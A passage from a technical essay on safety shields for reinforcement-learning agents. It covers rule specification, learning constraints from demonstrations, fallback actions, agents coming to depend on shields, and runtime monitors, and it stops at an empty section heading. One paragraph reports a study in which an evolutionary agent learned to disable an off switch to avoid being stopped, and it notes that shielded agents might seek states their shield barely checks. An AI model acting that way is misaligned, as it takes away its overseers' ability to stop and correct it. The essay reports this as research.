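A shield's formula must also use labels that the shield can read. In the tests in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which prescribed the names, GPT-4o's formulas had the right meaning in 8.3% of cases, or 14.7% when it was given five examples. It often invented names or used ones that didn't match. Newer models will probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But Newcomb and Ochoa let their models choose their own names, so their 83% may overstate how well those models would write formulas for a shield. The survey *Toward Safe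 LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. It concludes that the weak point in verification is getting a complete specification, not the algorithm that checks it.

### Can people catch the errors?

The obvious safeguard is to have a person read the formula. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well this works with 62 people, some of them trained in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag. Each position came with a specification for the blue team's plans, and the participant had to judge whether every plan that satisfied it would win. A shield's designer faces the same question, because a specification that permits even one losing plan is inadequate.

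The participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about sound ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed a losing plan. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. Most participants had little training, and engineers who know their own system should do better, but participants familiar with formal methods scored only slightly higher.

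*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that people trained in LTL also misunderstand it. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend pairing each formula with a plain explanation and a timeline that shows when it holds, but they did not test whether this helps readers catch more errors.

### Learning the rules from good drivers

Another approach is to infer the rules from expert behavior instead of writing them down. An expert driver who ignores a faster route probably has a reason, and a program can try to infer the rule from that choice. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) does this using only safe demonstrations. Its program learns from the demonstrations how the system moves, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and simulates the results. If a changed run would have received a higher reward than the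 expert's, the method assumes that it broke a rule, because the expert would otherwise have chosen it. A neural network is then trained to mark such runs as unsafe.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the region that the network marked as unsafe and the true unsafe region, divided by the area covered by either, averaged 0.71. The best earlier method averaged 0.43, although it also had data from runs that may have broken the rules. A planner using the learned maps spent between 4% and 9% of its time in forbidden areas, down from between 14% and 21%. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there because its controller cut across corners. The learned maps are accurate enough to be useful, but a shield based on them would also enforce their errors.

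If the engineers already know the form of the rule, a single demonstration may be enough. For one simulated robot that had to stay above a boundary of −3, the method placed the boundary at −2.98. For a second robot it placed the boundary at −2.05, which is too strict but safe. The earlier method placed the second robot's boundary at −3.99, which would let the robot go well past the true boundary.

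Inferring safety rules from expert demonstrations depends on knowing what the expert wanted. A driver who avoids a street out of habit makes it look forbidden. A driver who never uses the pavement provides evidence that it is forbidden only if the pavement would have been quicker. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) points out that different sets of rules can explain the same demonstrations, and that these methods look for the smallest set. They leave out any rule that isn't needed to explain the demonstrations, so an agent in more of a hurry than the expert may drive on the pavement.

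The learned rule also depends on the expert's vehicle. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under idealised conditions, these methods recover the set of states from which the expert could no longer avoid failure, which is larger than the set of failure states. For example, at 20 metres per second, a sports car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop before a wall, and a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. A program that learns from the lorry's driver forbids anything under 50 metres at that speed, which makes a sports car needlessly cautious. A program that learns from the sports car's driver forbids only distances under 25 metres, and a lorry whose shield treated everything beyond that as safe would hit the wall. The engineer can prevent the crash by treating the learned set as bad states and computing a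 new winning region with the lorry's own model.

Waga et al. and He et al. learn from labelled accidents, which avoids guessing at an expert's motives. But the accidents have to happen first, and if the labels miss soft contacts, the shield will not treat those contacts as unsafe.

### Trying the rules on scenarios

An engineer can also write down concrete scenarios, decide what the verdict should be in each, and have a program compare those verdicts with the formula's. One scenario is enough to show that the override formula is wrong. If condition e holds and the override is permitted, the verdict should be "violation", but the formula accepts the scenario. With this method, people judge cases and the computer handles the logic, which is probably the better division of labour given the results of Siu and colleagues. Koopman and colleagues found the collision in mid-braking in much the same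 way, by modelling the two cars' movements in time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that scenario tests can prove a car safe, because developers may tune the system to the listed cases, and passing those is weak evidence of how the car will handle others. The objection is weaker when the tests are used to check a specification, because a single failed scenario shows that the specification is flawed. But people can only test scenarios they have thought of. Formal proofs have the same limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the RSS distances separately for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. Such a proof rules out mistakes in the algebra, but it can't identify a situation that the rules omit.

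### Is a short list enough?

Every safety specification is probably incomplete, because a formula can refer only to labels that somebody has defined, and the world contains harms for which no label exists. The car industry's standard on the safety of intended functionality, as Koopman and colleagues describe it, sorts driving scenarios into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers can reduce the number of unknown unsafe scenarios by searching for new dangers, but they cannot prove by searching that none remain.

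A defender of shields can reply that a shield only needs to prevent a few severe harms, and the reward can discourage the rest. A missing rule doesn't weaken the protection that the other rules give. The list of rules can also be short because it names outcomes rather than causes. "Never hit a building" covers crashes caused by wind, a late turn or a misjudged corner, since the algorithm works backwards from the crash to everything in the model that could lead to it.

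I find this convincing only for some machines, but more convincing for a drone or a car than for most.

Listing only serious harms shifts much of the work from the specification to the model, which must then include every relevant cause of those harms. Sensors must also be able to detect the listed harms, and a crash is easier to detect than a cyclist's fear. The shield won't prevent milder harms that aren't on the list, so the agent will cause them whenever doing so increases its reward. Even a single rule needs numbers and exceptions. For example, defining a following distance that keeps a car from hitting anyone from behind takes six quantities, a special case for good brakes, and separate values for ice.

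Koopman and colleagues suggest a way to limit the damage from gaps in the specification. Outside the conditions that engineers have analysed, the car switches to a defensive mode and in most cases stops. A new model might drive below 20 km/h in many situations at first, and go faster only as engineers validate more of them. This reverses the usual default, because driving is restricted in each condition until engineers have validated it. The car is slower as a result, but lower speed reduces the harm in accidents of every kind, including those that the specification omits.

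## What happens when no safe action exists?

A car that stops whenever it meets unfamiliar conditions still needs somewhere safe to stop. On a motorway in fog, braking, changing lanes and driving on may all be dangerous, and a shield can only choose among the actions available to the car.

Engineers may discover that no safe action exists while they are building the shield, because the requirements conflict and no controller could satisfy them all. The problem can also arise during operation, when the system ends up outside the winning region and needs an action at the next step.

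### Finding a conflict in the requirements

If a specification is not realizable, a synthesis tool can produce a counter-strategy for the environment. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) point out that such a strategy can be hard to read even when the specification has only two short rules. They search instead for the shortest sequence of events that makes the rules conflict.

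Suppose a delivery drone has these two rules:

```
Rule 1:  G(low → X ground)
Rule 2:  G(person → ¬ground)
```

Here "low" means that the battery is low, "person" means that someone is standing on the landing pad, and "ground" means that the drone is on the pad. A controller could satisfy either rule alone.

The method unrolls the formula, which means that it writes a separate copy of every variable for each time step. It then looks for events that break a rule whatever the drone does. With a single step there are none, because rule 1 only demands something of the next step, and the method ignores demands that fall beyond the last step. With two steps, numbered 0 and 1, the question becomes:

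```
∃ low₀, person₀, low₁, person₁   ∀ ground₀, ground₁ :
¬[ (low₀ → ground₁) ∧ (person₀ → ¬ground₀) ∧ (person₁ → ¬ground₁) ]
```

The sign ∃ means "there are values of" and ∀ means "for all values of". A solver returns low₀ = true and person₁ = true. This means the battery runs low and then someone steps onto the pad, so the drone must be both on the pad and off it.

An engineer can use this to decide what to change. Fencing off the pad helps, and so does letting the drone land elsewhere, provided another site is always free. Giving the drone three steps to land does not help, because the search then finds a four-step sequence in which the person stays on the pad for three.

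Some conflicts arise only if the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose a drone with a low battery must pick one of two pads in the next step and land there one step later. A passer-by who heads for a pad in advance may choose the wrong one, but a passer-by who watches the drone can always block the pad it has picked. Rodríguez and colleagues call an explanation of a conflict conditional if the environment's moves depend on the agent's, and unconditional if those moves are a fixed sequence. In one of their examples, the shortest unconditional explanation takes four steps and the shortest conditional one takes two.

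Any conflict that the search finds proves that no shield exists. Finding no conflict doesn't prove that a shield exists, because the search for fixed sequences misses conflicts that depend on a reaction, and the conditional search covers only as many steps as it has tried. The conditional search is also far slower. On eight industrial benchmarks in two versions each, the faster of two methods searched for fixed sequences of up to 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. The conditional search took between 6 minutes and an hour and a half for 10 steps, and for 20 steps it gave no result in half of the cases. A specification with one deadline of 0.2 seconds and another of 20 seconds needs 100 steps.

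Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a drone that must avoid obstacles in turbulence. The unconditional explanation shows wind so strong that the drone crashes whatever it does. In the conditional explanation, the drone recovers from one gust before a stronger gust pushes it the opposite way. The designers could respond by assuming a maximum wind strength and a limit on how quickly the wind changes direction. These assumptions may make a shield possible, but its guarantee won't hold in a storm that violates them.

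### Outside the winning region

A system can be outside the winning region even when the specification is realizable. Engineers may switch on the shield mid-flight, when the drone is already too close to a wall. A model error can also let the system leave the region, as when the worn valve raised the tank from 93 to 96 litres in one second. A probabilistic shield may allow an action despite a 3% chance of a gust that pushes the drone out of the region, and sometimes that gust comes.

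No strategy can guarantee safety from a state with no safe action, as Georgescu and colleagues note, but a violation does not always follow, because the real environment is rarely as adversarial as the modelled one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) gives two examples that start outside the set of states in which a backup controller can keep the system safe. In one, the controller steers the system back into the set, and in the other, the system breaks the safety limits.

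Könighofer and colleagues say designers need to define a fallback for states with no safe action. They suggest either a fixed manoeuvre, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Other options are to allow the agent's chosen action or to call a person.

Engineers can test a fixed manoeuvre beforehand, and it doesn't rely on the model to rank actions when the model may be wrong. But it keeps the agent safe only from some states. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes an older design that accounts for this, the Simplex architecture. It hands control to a verified controller as soon as the next state would lie outside the region where that controller is guaranteed to work. This is stricter than an ordinary shield, because if the verified controller can only brake, the agent has to stay where braking is enough, even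 if swerving would have kept it safe elsewhere.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains the backup policy alongside the agent. The agent may take an action only if the risk of a violation would stay below a threshold with the backup policy in control from then on. Otherwise the backup policy acts immediately. The thresholds for all steps add up to at most the total risk limit. The paper proves that the agent keeps to this limit if the backup policy already does so from every starting state. The backup policy doesn't have to be the safest one possible, but the proof doesn't cover cases where no policy can meet the limit, such as a car that starts 10 metres from a wall at full speed.

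The proof also requires the shield to estimate the backup policy's risk correctly, and its estimates may be wrong early in training. If the shield lets unsafe actions through, the agent can get stuck proposing risky actions that once earned a high reward. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore give every rejected action a value of zero when the agent learns from it.

Letting the agent's action through provides no safety guarantee, as the static shield in the mine showed. It makes sense only if the agent is more likely to be right about the situation than the shield's model is.

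A person can help only if the shield calls early enough for them to respond. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work on a controller that calls an operator ahead of time for this reason. If a driver needs eight seconds to take over at 20 metres per second, the car travels 160 metres before they do, while an emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes only 25 metres. The shield therefore has to call while it still has safe actions of its own, and its guarantee ends when the person takes over. The paper lists workload, fatigue and an incomplete understanding of the automation as reasons why operators break safety rules, and it places its shield between the operator and the drone to catch such errors.

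### Fixed and relative limits

A probabilistic shield with a fixed risk limit can end up with no action to permit, whereas one with a relative limit, such as the δ-shield, always permits at least the safest action. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues also describe a combined approach that applies the fixed limit when at least one action meets it and otherwise permits only the safest action.

The table shows how these rules treat a drone that has three possible actions in each kind of weather:

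| Weather | Risks of the three actions | Permitted: fixed limit, 5% | Permitted: fixed limit with fallback | Permitted: relative limit, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0%, 2%, 8% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 0% |
| Gusty | 4%, 7%, 20% | 4% | 4% | 4%, 7% |
| Storm | 60%, 75%, 100% | none | 60% | all three |

With the fallback, the shield guarantees only that each action's risk is at most 5% or the lowest available, which in the storm is 60%. The relative limit does worse there because it allows any action with up to twice the lowest risk. That is 120%, so it blocks nothing in the most dangerous state. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues suggest raising δ to 1 in critical situations, which leaves only the safest action.

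Pranger and Könighofer's tool uses the fixed limit with the fallback. They call a state "dangerous" if no action meets the limit, and in such a state the tool automatically switches to the least unsafe actions. Engineers who report the limit should therefore also report how often the agent was in a dangerous state.

Dangerous states are rarer when the shield looks further ahead, but this takes more time, and a shield that computes its answers during operation may not finish before the agent has to act. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested such a shield in a two-player version of the game *Snake*, where it analysed the next crossing while the snake was still moving towards it. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about 3 seconds, and the worst cases near 30 steps took minutes. They give no upper bound on the computation time and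 recommend the method only where the agent has an alternative such as waiting, which a factory robot can do at a junction but a car can't do on a motorway.

### What the safest action leaves out

The "safest" action is the one with the lowest probability of breaking the specification, which may count a flood and a worn valve as equal violations. When the tank holds 96 litres and the valve opened one second ago, closing the valve is certain to break the three-second rule, while leaving it open might cause an overflow. The "safest" action is therefore to leave the valve open, even though this could flood the room.

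The remedy is to compute the fallback from a shorter specification that contains only the severe rules. If the only rule is that the tank must not overflow, closing the valve at 96 litres is safe, so the shield chooses it.

The probability of a violation also can't distinguish between actions once a violation is certain. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 20 metres from a wall, can brake at no more than 8 m/s² and cannot swerve, every action has a crash risk of 100%, so a rule that permits the least risky action permits all of them, including accelerating. But braking would reduce the impact speed from 20 m/s to about 9 m/s. To select braking, the shield needs a second measure, such as impact speed.

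### Giving control back

After a shield has replaced an action, it should return control to the agent or operator as soon as possible. Bloem and colleagues' early shields guaranteed this within a fixed number of steps, k. Humphrey and colleagues found that no such shield exists for a drone on a surveillance mission.

Their map has 15 waypoints. The drone may fly only between connected waypoints and must leave a restricted zone within two steps. Suppose an operator orders it to fly to waypoint 12, inside the zone, and stay there. The shield has to move it to waypoint 15. The planning software still has the drone's position as 12 and sends it to 13, which it can't reach directly from 15, so the shield sends it to 14 instead. If the operator then orders it back to 12, the shield has to divert it to 15 again. One correction can lead to endless further corrections, so no value of k works.

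An admissible shield gives a weaker guarantee. When it can guarantee to return control within some number of steps, it does so in the fewest steps possible. When it cannot, it picks the correction that would end the intervention soonest if the operator and the planner cooperate. For example, if the drone is at 14, the planner's model places it at 13 and the operator orders it to wait there, the shield can use the pause to catch up. With this cooperation, the shields for this map could return control within 5 to 7 steps, depending on which rules they enforced. They also handle further errors during the recovery, while the earlier shields were designed on the assumption that none would happen.

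The shield enforces every safety rule throughout, whether or not the operator cooperates. Cooperation determines only how long the intervention lasts. Assuming that the operator will cooperate is therefore much less risky than assuming that other drivers will brake, because an operator who doesn't cooperate loses only control of the mission.

### Replacements that cost more later

Two replacement actions can be equally safe now but lead to very different results later. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) show this in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that learns a model of its environment and estimates how much reward each action will bring.

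Their shield checks whether the agent's plan is safe for the next few steps. If it isn't, the shield makes a temporary copy of the estimates for nearby states and updates it by simulating many short runs in the learned model, correcting unsafe actions as it would in reality. The agent then picks the action that looks best in the updated copy. A separate safety controller, which the designers must supply, still checks that action before the agent takes it, so a poor simulation lowers the agent's reward without making it less safe.

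Jin and colleagues trained the agent in small grids and then changed them. In one test, new obstacles blocked the path it had learned. In another, a gate on its path stayed closed until the third step. The table shows how long the agent took to reach the goal, as a multiple of the shortest possible time, averaged over several starting points.

| Controller | Blocked path | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
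| No shield | collides | collides |
| Agent retrained in the changed grid | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions with "stop" | never arrives | 1.00 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | never arrives | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Stopping is safe in both grids. It is also the best action at the gate, which soon opens, but in front of the new obstacles it leaves the agent stuck forever. Jin and colleagues add that if the gate stayed closed until step 7 or later, the agent should go around, but the simple shield would still wait. The predictive shield takes longer to compute each step (1.15 seconds at horizon 1 in the blocked grid, against 0.72 for the retrained agent), and the agent must sometimes choose actions at random to escape loops.

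The method finds the best route only if the model is complete, the horizon is long enough and the obstacles stay still. An obstacle that can move one cell per step may be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half the cells in these grids. A shield that avoids all of them may leave the agent no route.

### When braking is the danger

In dense traffic the fallback itself may cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind, at the same speed, reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The car behind needs a gap of about 28 metres to avoid a collision. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s², a gap of 3 metres is enough, but the front car needs 67 metres of free road ahead instead of 25. With an obstacle 40 metres ahead of the front car and the other car 10 metres behind it, neither way of braking is safe.

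Ice causes a different problem because braking no longer works as it did in the designers' tests. If the tyres can manage only 1 m/s², stopping from 20 metres per second takes 200 metres. A shield that assumes 25 metres will let the agent keep driving long after it is too late to brake safely.

The shield therefore has to check, before it permits an action, that the fallback would work with the current grip and traffic. On ice it would make the car slow down early, because the stopping distance falls to 50 metres at 10 metres per second. This works only if the car detects the ice in time. If it detects the ice only by braking, it may already be too late for any fallback to avoid the crash.

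## What happens if the agent comes to depend on the shield?

When a shield and its fallback both fail, the agent has only its own policy to rely on. It may have learned very little about avoiding danger, because the shield kept it safe throughout training. How much it learned depends partly on which action the learning algorithm credits with the result when the shield overrides the agent's choice.

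### Who gets the credit for a replaced action?

Many algorithms estimate the return that follows each action in each state and store it as a value. Suppose all values start at 0 and every reward is an energy cost. The tank holds 95 litres, the valve has long been closed, and keeping it closed leads to a return of −20. The agent proposes to open the valve, and a post-shield keeps it closed.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to score the proposed action. The algorithm can credit "open" with the reward that actually followed, so that "open" gets the same value as "stay closed", or it can give "open" a penalty, say of 5. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends learning from the action that was carried out. In that case "open" gets no update, so it keeps its starting value. The same happens with a pre-shield, because the agent never tries the blocked action.

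| Scoring rule | Value of "open" | Value of "stay closed" | Choice if the shield disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | −20 | −20 | Either |
| Punish the proposed action | −25 | −20 | Stay closed |
| Credit only the executed action | 0 | −20 | Open |
| Pre-shield | 0 | −20 | Open |

While the shield works, the valve stays closed under every rule. Without it, two of the four rules lead the agent to open the valve at 95 litres, which can flood the room.

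Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, whether or not the agent is punished for the actions the shield corrects. Punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, partly because the agent is punished only in states it visits, and the shield keeps it out of the most dangerous ones. Punishment can also reduce reward. In their larger grid world, the only agent to find the best route ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for corrections.

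Some algorithms give the designer less choice about which action to record. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from actions its current policy has chosen. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that such an algorithm has to record the action the agent proposed, even when the shield replaced it. Unless the designer adds a penalty, the algorithm then credits the unsafe proposal with the result of the safe action.

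### Can an algorithm learn as if the shield were not there?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose actions are replaced. They prove that Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning action values, can ignore the replacements and converge to the policy that would be best without them. If the reward penalizes accidents heavily enough, that policy is safe without a shield.

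The proof requires the agent to take every action in every state repeatedly, but a shield blocks unsafe actions. As long as the shield works, the agent never opens the valve at 95 litres, so the algorithm has no data from which to learn that doing so is a bad idea.

Other algorithms do take the replacements into account, which has its own risks. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, but an evolutionary algorithm, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward, learned to disable it. Searching for reward in this way could also lead a shielded agent to favour states where its shield blocks little. That is harmless if the shield is right about those states, but the shield's model may have gaps in some of them.

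### Taking the shield away

Carr and colleagues removed their shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes in the six grid worlds described earlier, either all at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield acted fell from 1 to 0, so the agent sometimes carried out an unsafe action and experienced the result. The table gives the average number of violations across the six worlds.

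| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the abrupt switch-off, the agent broke the rules in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes, so it had clearly relied on the shield. Even so, it ended up safer than the agent that never had one. This is partly because it kept learning after the switch-off and had thousands of episodes to catch up, and partly because the worlds give rewards so rarely that unshielded agents often failed to learn the task. In one world, the unshielded agent hid in a corner and got an average reward of −100, when the best possible was 991.

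Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues got a less encouraging result in two-player *Snake*. They trained neural networks for 270,000 steps under an ordinary shield, an "informed" shield that also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action, or no shield. All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. But when the researchers removed the shields and tested the policies without further training, the agent trained without a shield won the most games. The informed shield narrowed the gap but did not close it.

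They suggest that the penalty arrives too early to be instructive. The shield penalizes an action that might lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded agent receives its penalty at the collision itself. The penalty is also the same for every blocked action, so with a risk limit of 1%, an action with a 2% risk is penalized as heavily as one with a 90% risk.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, removed a safety filter on purpose. They wanted a humanoid robot to walk without one, because its computing power is limited and its sensors are noisy. They first tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Their penalty grew with the size of the filter's correction, so the agent learned how far off its proposal had been. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a similar penalty for a simulated drone flying a figure of eight:

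```
reward − α · ‖proposed command − executed command‖²
```

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The next table puts the three studies side by side.

| Task and training | Result with shield | Result without shield |
|---|---|---|
| *Snake*, games won out of 1,000: | | |
| Ordinary shield | 906 | 698 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 919 | 776 |
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Navigation, share of runs that reached the goal: | | |
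| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Drone, return out of 250: | | |
| Filter and weak penalty (α = 1) | 214 | 31 |
| Filter and strong penalty (α = 100) | 202 | 202 |
| Neither | 200 | 222 |

In the navigation task, the agent trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent that had never had one. Adding the penalty during training recovered most of the loss. But an agent trained with the penalty alone came within 0.8 percentage points of the agent trained with both, a gap that could easily be chance over 1,000 test environments. The filter's benefit was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances. The agent trained with both then reached the goal in 91.7% of runs, against 87.6% for the agent trained with the penalty alone.

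With the filter on, the drone earned its highest return at α = 1, but a designer who tunes for that return gets a policy that is nearly useless without the filter. At α = 100, the drone earned about 5% less but flew equally well with or without the filter. Without it, all the drones broke their limits, though those with the strongest penalty did so less often. The unfiltered drone's return of 222 is therefore misleading as a sign of safety, because the figure of eight extends slightly beyond the permitted area and following it closely means breaking the limits.

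Yang and colleagues trained a policy with a filter and a penalty, then ran it on the real robot without a filter. It avoided obstacles and climbed steps 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the filter or penalty could not climb. These demonstrations show that the approach can work on hardware, but they are too few to estimate how often it fails.

### Dependence as a matter of luck

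The most careful study of whether agents come to depend on a shield is *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), by Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues. Run-time assurance is another name for shield-like components. They trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each configuration, and tested every final policy with and without its protection. They found that agents sometimes become dependent on it.

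In a two-dimensional simulation of one spacecraft docking with another, PPO agents trained without a penalty for shield interventions succeeded in 92% of tests with the shield and 34% without it. Agents trained with the penalty succeeded in 73% with the shield and 46% without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty succeeded about as often without the shield (92%) as with it (89%). Agents that balanced a pendulum never became dependent. Even within one configuration, some agents depended on the shield and others did not, though they differed only in random seed.

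This makes it hard to infer dependence from a single training run, and it is a reason to be cautious about the smaller studies. Hamilton and colleagues also found that the agents that most consistently did best when tested without protection had been trained without it, with a penalty for breaking the rules. They recommend training with both protection and a penalty only when exploration itself has to be safe.

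### Faster learning, less experience

Shields often speed up learning because the agent wastes fewer episodes. In one of Carr and colleagues' mazes, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With one, it survived for about 47 steps and reached the exit, so it received the reward it needed to learn from. Shields help less where crashes aren't the main obstacle. In a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, an agent moving at random reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield improved learning only slightly in that task.

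When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined the filter with the penalty and safe starting positions, the drone passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching that return in a simulator took roughly twice as much computing time. The trade-off would be much better on a physical drone, where flights are the main expense.

Shielding narrows the agent's range of experience, and how much depends on how the shield intervenes. Hamilton and colleagues compared methods that make small corrections early with methods that leave the agent alone until the last moment, then hand control to a backup. Late intervention led to higher returns sooner, which they attribute to the greater variety of situations the agent encountered.

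A learned shield can suffer from the same shortage. Once the agent behaves well, new data contain few dangerous states, and a neural network trained only on recent data may stop recognizing them. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that avoids this by keeping old unsafe and nearly unsafe experiences in its training data.

### When does learning still converge?

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield need not disturb the usual convergence guarantees. To the agent, the shield and the environment together form one larger MDP, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges on this one. For this to hold, the agent must observe the shield's state where it matters, such as how long the valve has held its position, and a post-shield must choose any substitute action by a fixed rule.

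The agent converges to the best policy for the shielded environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, in the long run, this policy and the filter together perform as well as the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and is as permissive as possible. The guarantee applies only if the same filter stays on after training, a condition that *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to cooperate with their filters, calls critical. In *Snake*, a simple agent trained with a shield won 96 of 100 games with the shield on, while one trained without it won 54 when the researchers added the shield afterwards.

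An adaptive shield breaks the condition that its rule stays constant. In the tank example, the limit for opening the valve rose from 87 to 93 litres once the agent had ruled out the faulty valves. At 89 litres, proposing "open" leaves the valve closed before the change and opens it afterwards. If the algorithm attributes each result to the proposed action, the value it learned for "open" at 89 litres before the change is the value of staying closed. It has to relearn that value after the change, and an agent that has stopped exploring by then may never do so. This reduces reward but not safety, as long as the new shield is sound.

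If the shield eventually stops changing, learning can still converge from that point on, provided the agent keeps exploring. The interval shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is a similar case, because it loosens as its estimates approach the true values. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues does not cover a shield that keeps changing, such as one that tracks a drifting environment.

### If the shield fails

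Suppose the worn valve has taken the tank to 96 litres and the shield now permits every action. In simulation, an agent that trained without a shield has probably opened the valve at 94 or 95 litres and flooded the tank often enough to learn to close the valve at 96. The shielded agent has never been in this state, so its policy there is a guess, and the shield no longer protects it.

The evidence shows that an agent can come to depend on its shield, but not that this usually happens. In *Snake* and in the navigation task, agents trained with a shield did worse without it than agents that never had one. They did better in Carr and colleagues' grid worlds, where learning continued. The pendulum agents lost nothing when the shield was removed. All these experiments removed the shield completely, whereas a shield with a modelling error may fail in only a few states. Complete removal isn't necessarily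 the harsher test, because those few states may well be the ones the agent has seen least.

Nor does unshielded training prepare an agent for a danger that training never contains, such as methane and high water together in the mine.

If a system's shield might fail, its designer can strongly penalize the agent whenever the shield corrects it, and accept a somewhat lower reward. For agents that learn from recorded examples, *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) instead proposes alternating ordinary training with steps that pull the policy towards the shield's corrected actions. This teaches the agent what to do as well as what to avoid. In a simulator, where accidents are harmless, the designer can also switch the shield off gradually.

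## Can shield failures be found before deployment?

An agent that relies on its shield is only as safe as the shield, so engineers need to find the shield's faults before deployment. A correctness proof rules out errors in the shield's logic, but it assumes that the model, sensors and labels are correct, that the shield responds in time, and that its code correctly implements the mathematics.

A shield can fail by responding too late, even when everything else about it is right. Some safety filters solve an optimisation problem every time the controller acts. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), it is hard to bound how long this takes for many systems, and the filter may lose its guarantee if the solver fails or finishes late. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 2 metres during a 0.2-second delay.

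A single wrong character in a shield's code can make it fail. If a programmer writes the tank's limit for opening the valve as "> 94" instead of "≥ 94", the shield permits an opening that can make the tank overflow. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) removes this risk by using theorem provers to derive verified executable code from a verified model. The model may still misdescribe the physical environment, so the system checks for this at run time.

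### Checks that come out of the proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed the method behind such checks. Their example is another water tank, in which the controller chooses the net flow f, between −1 and 1 litre per second, at least once every ε seconds. The level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. From the proof that the tank never overflows, a theorem prover derives a formula that compares two successive readings:

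```
−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε
x⁺ = x + f · t
x ≥ 0,   x⁺ ≥ 0,   0 ≤ t ≤ ε
```

Here x⁺ is the new level and t is the time since the last reading. The first line checks the controller's choice, the second checks the water, and the third checks that the level is possible and the controller acted in time. If all three hold, the safety proof applies to what has just happened.

Suppose m is 100 litres, ε is 1 second and the controller chooses a flow of 0.5 litres per second when the tank holds 90 litres. One second later the level should be 90.5 litres. If the gauge shows 90.8, the second line is false and a verified fallback action takes over. A real monitor needs some slack, because no pipe matches its equation exactly.

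This check may come too late near the top of the tank. At 99.5 litres the model permits a flow of 0.5, but if the real flow is 0.8, the tank overflows before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor. The engineer sets a bound on how far the real flow may deviate from the chosen one, say 0.2, and the monitor permits a flow of at most 0.3 at this level. Safety is not guaranteed if the real deviation exceeds this bound, and Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible without such a bound.

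These monitors work during operation, like the environment checker in Georgescu and colleagues' repair loop, but engineers can also run them in supervised trials before deployment. Frequent alarms show that the model needs revision. A trial without alarms is weaker evidence that the model is adequate, because it covers only the situations that came up, and a monitor cannot detect a crane that none of its variables describe.

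### Three million runs

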